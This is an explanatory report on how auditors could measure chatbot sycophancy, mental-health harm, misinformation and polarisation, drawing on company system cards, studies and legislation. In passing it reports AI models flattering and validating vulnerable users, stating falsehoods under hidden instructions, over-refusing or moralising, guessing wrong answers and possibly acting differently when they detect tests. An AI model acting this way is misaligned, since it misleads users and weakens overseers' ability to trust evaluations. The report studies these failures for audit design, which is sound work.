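Companies published some sycophancy results in 2026, but they are hard to compare. Anthropic uses Petri 2.0, its open-source tool for auditing behaviour, which scores models from 1 to 10, where lower is better. In April, its Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, and noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). The score combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is, so a middling result could mean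 mild flattery in many conversations or dangerous validation in a few. An auditor would want to treat these cases very differently.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. But in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reported that the model was "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. It more often obeyed hidden instructions to state things it knew to be false when it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. In these cases the model defers to the business that writes the instructions rather than to the user, but the user may not notice the difference. If the maker of the café chatbot told it to say that most new cafés succeed, the man with the café plan would still get the encouragement he wanted.

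OpenAI's August system card, which covers the models most people got in ChatGPT at the time, has no section on sycophancy. The closest result is for emotional reliance, where 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy in long simulated conversations, down from 98.9% for the previous default model. OpenAI considers these results largely comparable and stresses that it made the test deliberately hard, so they don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. The company may well run the sycophancy tests it promised in 2025, but outsiders can't check results it hasn't published.

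### Do the tests measure sycophancy?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is named after. If several tests all measured sycophancy, products that did well on one should usually do well on the others. There are signs that this doesn't always happen. Claude Opus 4.7 had a good Petri score, yet Anthropic's own expert testers reported that it was prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". A chatbot can have a low average sycophancy score and still give way in the situations that skilled testers look for, so a single score could miss a weakness.

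The company figures don't show how closely the three kinds of test agree, because the figures come from different models, prompts and scales. An auditor could find out by running the same 20 products through all three tests and comparing the rankings. If the rankings differed a lot, a certificate should list separate results for factual pushback, approval of bad conduct and escalation, because in an average, a good result on one test would offset a bad result on another.

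Most of these tests are too large for people to grade, so an AI judge grades them. Cheng and colleagues checked their judge's labels against human ratings, and the gaps they found are too big for occasional grading mistakes to explain. Mistakes matter much more when a product is close to a pass mark. Suppose a chatbot wrongly approves of the user in 4% of replies, and the judge mislabels 5% of replies in each direction. The judge will flag about 8.6% of replies, and more than half of those flags will be wrong. A 5% limit would then fail the chatbot even though it met the limit. Auditors can correct for this if people grade a random sample of the same replies without knowing which product wrote them.

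It is also hard to say when agreement is wrong. Agreeing with a woman who wants to leave a violent partner is not sycophantic, however much she wants to hear it. Cheng and colleagues found that changing only the style of a reply, from machine-like to warm and human, made no significant difference to whether people felt they were right or wanted to make amends. An auditor should therefore grade what the reply endorses and mostly ignore how friendly it sounds.

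A badly designed test can reward needless contradiction. All 2,000 Reddit posts came from people whom the forum had judged to be wrong, so a chatbot that told everyone they were wrong would get a perfect score. Suppose an auditor adds posts from people who were in the right, and tests two chatbots on 100 posts of each type. The first approves of 20 people who were wrong and 95 who were right. The second approves of 5 who were wrong but only 50 who were right. The second chatbot would score higher on the original test, although it misjudges 55 people and the first misjudges 25.

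Besides sycophancy, Anthropic tracks "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, and found slightly more of them in Claude Sonnet 5 even as sycophancy fell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to add excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats. A fair standard would set limits on both faults, so that a company could not pass by making its chatbot unpleasant.

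A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 could apparently distinguish most tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Auditors could check for this by grading a sample of real conversations, with users' consent, and comparing the results with those from simulated conversations.

Given these problems, failing a product for missing a fixed sycophancy score would be premature. Comparing a product's new version with the old one is much easier to defend, because most flaws in the test affect both versions. If a company ran the 2,000 Reddit posts through each version and approval rose from 51% to 56%, the rise would probably not be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about three points. Such a test might well have caught the GPT-4o update. But a product that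 has always been sycophantic would keep passing, so the auditor would also need to compare it with competing products and with human answers.

### California's attempts at a definition

California legislators tried to limit sycophancy through SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. The version of 25 June, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), would have required companies to prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses to children. The bill defined a response as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and as excessively sycophantic if it would also probably do serious damage to the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

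Suppose a 14-year-old girl tells a chatbot that she wants to stop speaking to a friend who forgot her birthday, and it replies that she deserves better. To apply the June definition, an auditor would first have to show that the reply validates what she wants, which is fairly easy. The auditor would then have to show that the reply's main purpose or effect is to increase engagement. To show purpose, they would need the company's internal documents. To show effect, they would need an A/B test of whether validation brings children back more often, and would still have to argue that the increase in engagement matters more than other effects, such as comforting her.

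The auditor's last and hardest step would be to show that such replies are likely to impair her ability to decide for herself. Showing that they changed her mind would not be enough, because good advice does that too. The Stanford experiments come closest to measuring this, but they measured adults' willingness to make up after a conflict, not their autonomy. Repeating them with children would raise ethical problems. The definition also ignores accuracy. Under it, a chatbot that flattered children for no commercial reason, and without affecting how much they used it, would not have counted as sycophantic.

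The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, dropped both definitions. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, companies that let children use their companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

Disproportionate praise is much easier to test for, because an auditor can judge it from a transcript without proving why the company allowed it or how it affected the child. The auditor could have teachers rate a few hundred poems by children, then submit the poems to the chatbot from a child's account. If weak poems got nearly as much praise as excellent ones, the praise would clearly be out of proportion to the work. The teachers would also need to know the context, since a nervous seven-year-old's first poem may deserve more encouragement than it would get in a competition.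 Where the teachers disagreed, the auditor should not count the chatbot's reply as a failure.

Even then, the auditor could not fail a product just because it sometimes flattered children. The law requires reasonable measures and sets no maximum rate, so the auditor would have to look at what steps the company took to reduce flattery and whether those steps worked. Two competent auditors could read the same transcripts and reach different conclusions.

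The new wording is also narrower. "You're right, stop speaking to her" contains no praise or flattery, although it is the kind of validation that made people in the Stanford study less willing to repair a conflict. The same list in the law includes some related behaviour, such as encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, but not simply agreeing with a child who is wrong.

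## How can mental-health harm be tested before and after release?

Before release, companies and researchers test for mental-health harm mostly with invented patients, because it would be unethical to give an untested chatbot to people in crisis. After release, they can also study real users through trials, chat logs, medical case reports and companies' own monitoring. These methods are more realistic, but except for randomised trials, they rarely show whether the chatbot caused the harm.

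### Clinician-written cases

The simplest test uses vignettes, short cases in which clinicians describe a patient and decide in advance what a good response would be. Researchers led by the Icahn School of Medicine in New York tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on cases from 21 medical specialties. They ran each case in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race or gender. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that the product showed its suicide-crisis alert inconsistently, including when users described specific plans for self-harm. Variations are useful because the product has a fault if the alert appears for one patient but not for another in equal danger, whatever clinicians think of the alert's wording.

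Many vignette tests are small. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, two psychotherapists acted out 12 scripted scenarios about suicide and substance use with an on-screen therapist that ran on GPT-4o. Two other psychotherapists found problematic responses in 29% of the conversations. If each tester ran each scenario once, that would be 7 of 24 conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be between 15% and 49%.

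A short vignette also makes the danger easy to spot. Common Sense Media (2025), a US group that reviews technology for families, studied how chatbots respond to teenagers and found that those on every platform it tested overlooked clear signs of a crisis, which it called "missed breadcrumbs". Sometimes this happened because the chatbots followed a side issue or looked for a physical illness.

### Simulated patients

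A longer test needs a patient who can react to what the chatbot writes. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had an AI model play the patient for up to ten exchanges. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief, help with a risky plan or a close bond with the chatbot. Each of the 30 resulting patients talked to each of nine models three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

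Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the patients, with instructions to stay in character while trying to draw out unsafe replies. Another Claude model scored every conversation on 13 mental-health risks, each from 1 to 10 (worst).

The researchers mainly looked for replies that would be kind to most people but bad for a particular patient. Suppose the man with the café plan has slept three hours a night for a week, feels better than ever and wants to spend all his savings by Friday. These are typical signs of mania, so encouragement that would only flatter someone else could ruin him.

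Simulated patients with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder received the least concerning. Healthy simulated users who wanted the same things got safer replies, so the requests alone did not explain the problem. Scores worsened as conversations went on. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except xAI's Grok models. Grok 4 had the worst average score of the nine models.

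Weilnhammer and colleagues also took 482 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points better than in the originals. This modest improvement didn't fade significantly, so an auditor should record when a conversation first goes wrong as well as how it ends. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) also want safety assessments to follow the whole conversation.

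To check the AI judge, 27 doctors rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a second doctor, but neither was very reliable. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team agreed with the judge more closely, but had also helped to write the patient profiles. Given the disagreement among doctors, it seems fairest to fail a product only for replies that nearly all clinicians on a panel consider dangerous.

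Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the safest average score, 1.02, in a test where Claude models played the patients and did the scoring. When the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 for both roles, Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9. That is still better than the runner-up's 3.02, but the researchers didn't retest the runner-up with GPT-5. An OpenAI judge also rescored all 810 conversations and mostly agreed with the Claude judge, so biased scoring probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The choice of simulated patient could still matter. An auditor would do better to use models from several companies as patients and judges.

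The researchers tested the models through an API, without the hidden instructions, memory and extra safeguards of the products people use. Those products could be safer than these results suggest, or more dangerous if memory reinforces a delusion. The scores also don't measure how often ordinary users receive bad replies, because the simulated patients were trying to provoke bad replies.

The tests also vary in realism. In 80% of their ratings, the 27 doctors found the simulated users broadly plausible or genuine. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) evaluated VERA-MH, a similar automated test for suicide risk, and clinicians in that study gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that test material should reflect how vulnerable people really use chatbots, including over very long conversations. Ten exchanges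 is short by that standard. The 19 people in the Stanford study that JCOTS describes had exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages each with chatbots.

### What zero failures would prove

If a chatbot gets through 3,000 independent test conversations with suicidal patients without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 0.1%. A chatbot that failed at that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of passing every test. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Over a million conversations with people at risk, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures.

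The true failure rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests can't show that. To show a rate below one in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. A pass mark should therefore set the highest acceptable failure rate and require enough tests to rule out anything higher. The auditor also needs to fix the number of tests in advance and see every result. Otherwise the company could run several batches and submit only one that had no failures.

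The tests also have to be independent. If an auditor ran 30 simulated patients 100 times each, and the chatbot always treated a given patient the same way, the 3,000 conversations would amount to only 30 tests, and the upper bound would be nearly 10%. Repeated runs in the *Nature Medicine* study tended to produce similar scores, so a standard should require many different patients, not just many conversations.

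Checking real conversations avoids some of these problems. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with a chatbot built for mental health. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, a mental-health chatbot company. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations found no case of suicide risk in which the chatbot failed to offer crisis resources, and three mentions of non-suicidal self-injury that it didn't respond to properly. On published tests about suicide and self-injury, the same chatbot produced harmful content in 0.4% to 11.27% of cases, compared with 29% to 54.4% for general-purpose models. Hard tests can make a product look much worse than it is in ordinary use.

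But the upper bound on missed suicide risk depends on how many of the 20,000 conversations involved suicide risk, and most presumably did not. If 400 did, zero failures would rule out only miss rates above about 0.75%. An auditor should ask for the number of at-risk conversations before relying on the total.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

None of these tests measures how a chatbot affects the person using it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of these effects, run by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 981 people, whose average age was 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics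 or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both.

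People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is the trial's most worrying result, but participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a time, so people who became lonelier for other reasons may have talked more.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it showed little difference. Fang and colleagues reported in March 2025 that people in the voice groups were less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, at the same amount of daily use. Even this difference is doubtful, because voice also led people to talk for longer, so comparing people at equal use removes part of its effect. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous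 and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as finding no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The trial is also a poor guide to severe harm. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, whereas people in delusional spirals may talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a trial of this size would include fewer than one such person on average.

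Heavy users deserve particular attention. In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated analysis to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. An auditor who sampled conversations at random could easily miss these users.

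A trial aimed at these people could randomly assign extra protections, so that nobody would get a more dangerous chatbot than they already had. The company might offer half of its heaviest users a daily limit, or a version that challenges odd beliefs more firmly, while the others kept the existing product. If the protected group then slept better and saw more of their friends than the others, that would be good evidence that the existing product was doing harm. However, the company might need a great many participants to detect a small average difference.

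### Chat logs, case reports and medical records

The chat logs of the 19 people in the Stanford study show what severe cases look like. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), some participants answered a survey the researchers advertised online and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Several had already told their stories to the press. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no apparent evidence of delusions.

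Leaving out logs without delusions makes sense in a study of how delusional spirals develop, but it means the study cannot show how often long conversations lead to delusions or which chatbot behaviours make them more likely. Suppose the chatbots had called users' ideas revolutionary in 40% of their replies. Such flattery would be a weak explanation if the figure were also 40% among equally heavy users who came to no harm, but a strong lead if it were 5%. The next step is to collect logs from unharmed heavy users. Meanwhile, auditors can use the 19 logs to write more realistic simulated patients.

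Clinical case reports, unlike the logs, include a doctor's examination of the patient. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of literature up to March 2026, brings together 35 sources, most of them about individual cases. It covers symptoms "temporally associated" with chatbot use, meaning they appeared during or after it. Such reports are weak evidence that chatbot use caused the symptoms. A patient who enters hospital often stops using the chatbot and starts medication in the same week, so recovery doesn't show which of the two helped.

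Medical records could cover far more people. Researchers might compare how often the same person needed psychiatric care in months of heavy chatbot use and in other months, which would rule out lasting differences between people, such as a family history of illness. But early illness could still be causing the heavy use, since someone who is becoming manic may stay up all night talking to a chatbot. To tell which came first, researchers would need the dates of both the heavy use and the first symptoms. They could get the dates of use from company logs, but only if they could link those logs to health records, as Prinstein proposes.

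Some evidence suggests that distress precedes dependence on chatbots. Diel and colleagues describe a study that assessed 3,843 adolescents at two points in time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Chatbots could still cause harm, because people who turn to them when already unwell may be the ones a bad reply hurts most.

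### OpenAI's estimates

Companies can look for signs of harm across all their users, as part of what medicines regulators call post-market monitoring. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the post that prompted Georgetown Law's list of questions. The last column of the table applies the post's percentages to 1.2 billion users. This assumes that the rates have not changed and that all 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT in a given week.

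| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and what a good reply looks like, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to assess real conversations. For suicide, the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, while the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent. The three groups of users overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

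OpenAI doesn't say these figures measure harm caused by ChatGPT, and many of these people would have shown the same signs without it. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how common the signs are among similar people who don't use chatbots, or whether the signs become more common as people use ChatGPT more.

OpenAI described the figures as an initial analysis and warned that they could change materially as its methods and users changed. The emotional-reliance score in its later system card for GPT-5.6 measures the model's replies in test conversations, not the share of users who have become dependent.

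The same post reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental-health conversations by an estimated 65% in real use. On OpenAI's own test, compliance with the desired behaviour rose from 27% to 92%. That jump probably exaggerates the improvement. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built its new mental-health tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, which would have lowered the first score. When clinicians compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o, they found 39% fewer undesirable replies, a smaller but still substantial gain.

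Those clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Whether a product met a 95% compliance requirement would therefore depend a good deal on whose judgement the automated grader was trained to match.

### When most alerts are wrong

OpenAI noted that even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones when a condition is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who have signs of psychosis or mania (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). If 0.07% of a million users, or 700 people, have the signs, the detector catches 630 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,300, or 9,993 people, so only about 6% of its 10,623 alerts are correct.

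The detector would flag about 1.06% of users, 15 times the true share. OpenAI did not publish its own system's accuracy in the post, so outsiders can't tell how much of its 0.07% figure comes from false alarms, or whether the company corrected for them.

A certificate should not limit the number of alerts, because a company could meet the limit by making its detector less sensitive, which would leave more people without help. The certificate also should not rely on how well the chatbot replies in flagged conversations unless clinicians have first checked the flags. Suppose about 6% of flagged people are really ill, and the chatbot replies well to only half of them but to 99% of the people flagged by mistake, who are easy to answer. It would score about 96% overall and meet a 95% pass mark. The auditor should have clinicians review a random sample of the alerts and then grade the replies to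 confirmed cases separately.

People whom the detector misses are harder to find. In this example, there are 70 among more than 989,000 unflagged users, or about one in 14,000, so clinicians could read thousands of users' conversations without finding one. Running simulated patients through the detector and counting how many it catches would be more practical, but this works only if the simulated patients resemble real ones.

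How accurate the alerts need to be depends on what the company does with them. Showing a helpline number to 16 people when one of them needs it does little harm. Locking their accounts or calling the police would be much harder to justify.

### Evidence of benefit

A chatbot could avoid most of these failures by refusing to talk about feelings, but some people would lose something useful. In a trial by Heinz and colleagues, adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of an eating disorder used Therabot, a generative AI chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, reports that their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Therabot was the first generative AI chatbot for mental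 health to show clinical results in a published trial.

This is encouraging, but the comparison was with a waiting list, so some of the improvement may have come from regular attention or from expecting to get better. The trial also can't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist. Researchers built Therabot for treatment, so its results don't carry over to ChatGPT or a companion app. The trial does show that randomised trials of chatbots are possible in people with symptoms. A pass mark could draw on such trials by requiring that a product still gives useful support to people in distress, as well as limiting dangerous replies.

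### What remains unknown

Diel and colleagues searched five databases and reviewed 119 papers on mental-health harm from chatbots (*npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026). They list 22 types of harm, drawn from 32 conceptual papers about what could go wrong. The list is a good source of ideas for tests, but it doesn't prove that chatbots cause these harms.

The strongest evidence comes from a few experiments suggesting that people who hand mental work to a chatbot do worse on later tasks, a harm that rarely makes the news. Nobody has studied the long-term effects. There are 36 papers on emotional dependence, but they are mostly surveys taken at a single moment, and researchers have not properly validated the questionnaires against clinical diagnoses. There are only seven papers on psychosis, of which six are conceptual and one tests chatbots on simulated users. Among 29 studies of chatbots as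 mental-health support, 18 used vignettes or similar tests. Diel and colleagues conclude that the causal link between a bad reply and a user's mental health "remains unresearched".

The review includes preprints and does not assess the quality of the studies it covers. It also excludes papers about benefits by design, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

Researchers who advise the US Congress have reached similar conclusions. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wrote in August that much of what is known comes from short-term studies or company disclosures, and suggested that Congress consider funding long-term research. In November, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health. The *Spotlight* reported that the Food and Drug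 Administration, which regulates medical devices, had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. It also reported that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, and that experts doubt whether some of the safeguards work.

Some companies told GAO's researchers or the public that their mental-health chatbots had been tested, or were being tested, in randomised trials. Those trials could fill part of the gap if the companies recorded new delusions, self-harm and withdrawal from friends as carefully as improvement, and published the results whether or not they were favourable.

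## What can an auditor measure about misinformation and polarisation?

An auditor can count a chatbot's false statements with little more than a list of questions, a public account and people who know the answers. Misinformation tests are therefore common and fairly cheap, although their results often seem to conflict. Polarisation is harder to measure because it is a change in how users feel, which a transcript doesn't show. Good experiments on it are much rarer.

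### Three ways to spread a falsehood

A chatbot can make an error that the user did not suggest. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports that Grok misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

A chatbot can also accept a falsehood contained in the question. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), testers asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of the chatbots rejected the premise.

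Finally, a chatbot can produce a falsehood on request, for example by writing a fake news report about a rigged election. The user knows the report is false, so the people at risk are those who read it later. An auditor should score these three failures separately, because they hurt different people and need different fixes.

### The broadcasters' study

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest studies of errors in chatbots' news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs and graded the answers.

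In the EBU study, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. People usually quote this figure, but it covers several kinds of fault. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. The 20% figure is more relevant to a misinformation audit, because crediting a true statement to the wrong broadcaster is a real fault but doesn't mislead the reader about the event itself. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, which EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing.

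The BBC had run a smaller study earlier in 2025. Between that study and the larger one, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own results fell from 51% to 37%, according to the EBU and BBC. The two organisations followed the larger study with a toolkit that sorts failures into types. These include an over-confident tone, refusal to answer legitimate news questions, and excessive sensitivity to how the user words a question, which covers sycophancy.

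Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026. By then the figure was nine months old, and the makers had updated the products it described. The graders also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU used the results to argue for rules that protect public broadcasters. The grades could still be right, but an auditor would want people from outside the news industry to regrade a sample.

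A single round of questions can also miss errors that come and go. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. None of the chatbots repeated the core falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated policies as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. One abandoned a coherent answer altogether. An auditor who asked each question only once could pass or fail a product because of the day they asked.

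### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

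The rise in false answers from 18% to 35% is partly a result of chatbots refusing less often. In August 2024, they declined to answer 31% of the time, and a year later they always answered. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. The share of all claims they debunked also rose, from 51% to 65%. Whether the chatbots got worse therefore depends on how bad a refusal is. NewsGuard's multilingual audit counted refusals as failures. On that basis, *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of false answers.

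NewsGuard tests each false claim on a chatbot with three prompts, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025): a neutral one, a leading one worded as if the claim were true, and a malicious one designed to get round the chatbot's safeguards. Averaging the results can hide important differences between chatbots. Suppose one chatbot repeats the false claim in 5% of neutral tests, 15% of leading ones and 70% of malicious ones, while another does so in 25%, 30% and 35%. Both average 30%, but the second is five times as likely to repeat the claim to someone who asks a neutral question.

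The samples are also small, with ten claims and three prompts for each, or 30 answers per chatbot. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers and Gemini in 16.67%, according to The Decoder, a difference of two answers. Claude's true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 26%, so the audit can't show which of the two was better. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because NewsGuard has to pick new claims as the news changes. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* attributed the chatbots' high rate of 28.49% in June 2025 to a month of major breaking news.

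In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard jointly tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked one neutral and one leading question about each narrative and left out the malicious prompts. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. For example, Meta AI affirmed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and only raised doubts about it in the sixth paragraph.

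A Google spokesperson objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first point is correct, so these results don't measure the share of all answers that mislead people. To estimate that share, an auditor would need a random sample of real questions, which only the companies have. Rare questions are still a fair test of how a product handles propaganda.

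NPR also ran the questions through search engines, which gives a baseline that most audits lack. Chatbots left the falsehood unchallenged less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. The scoring favoured search engines, since a page of results passed if it had one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood. Chatbots still did better, which fits AISI's finding that people who researched politics with a chatbot were no worse informed than people who searched the web.

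Some audits check the sources of chatbots' answers. Reporters Without Borders found chatbots passing on content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Sources are worth recording separately from accuracy, because a chatbot may cite propaganda to debunk it.

Products can rank very differently when an auditor counts every mistake. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of answers contained at least one factual error, such as a wrong date or number. ChatGPT did best at 9%, while Claude, which had the lowest rate in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, had errors in 41% of its answers. The tests covered different versions of the products, which may explain part of the reversal. They also measure different abilities, since a chatbot can be good at spotting propaganda and still get dates wrong,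 especially if it writes long, detailed answers.

### Guessing

Many volunteered errors are guesses. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests models on hard factual questions and records whether they answer correctly, partially or wrongly, or decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to 59% of those questions, not to 59% of all questions.

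Guessing rates varied widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest. The last column of the table multiplies each rate by the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Figures marked "about" were calculated from the published scores. So was the range for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more accurate than Opus 5.5 but less accurate than Claude Fable 5.2.

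| Model and effort setting | Correct answers | Guessing rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 65% to 79% | 59% | 12% to 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

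Fable 5.2 guesses at nearly the same rate as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it can answer more questions correctly, so it has fewer chances to guess. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest guessing rates on the benchmark, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining almost every question it can't answer correctly, no matter how few it can answer. A certificate should therefore set limits on both wrong answers and refusals.

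Companies' own figures can be very different from independent ones. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% within hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions and the denominator, so a rate reported without either is nearly useless to an auditor. The Artificial Analysis benchmark also tests recall, while ChatGPT can search the web.

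### Measuring polarisation

The usual measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer. Researchers ask people to rate each party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). If a Democrat gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 25, the gap between the ratings is 50. Some studies use only the rating of the other side, because the gap also widens when people grow fonder of their own side.

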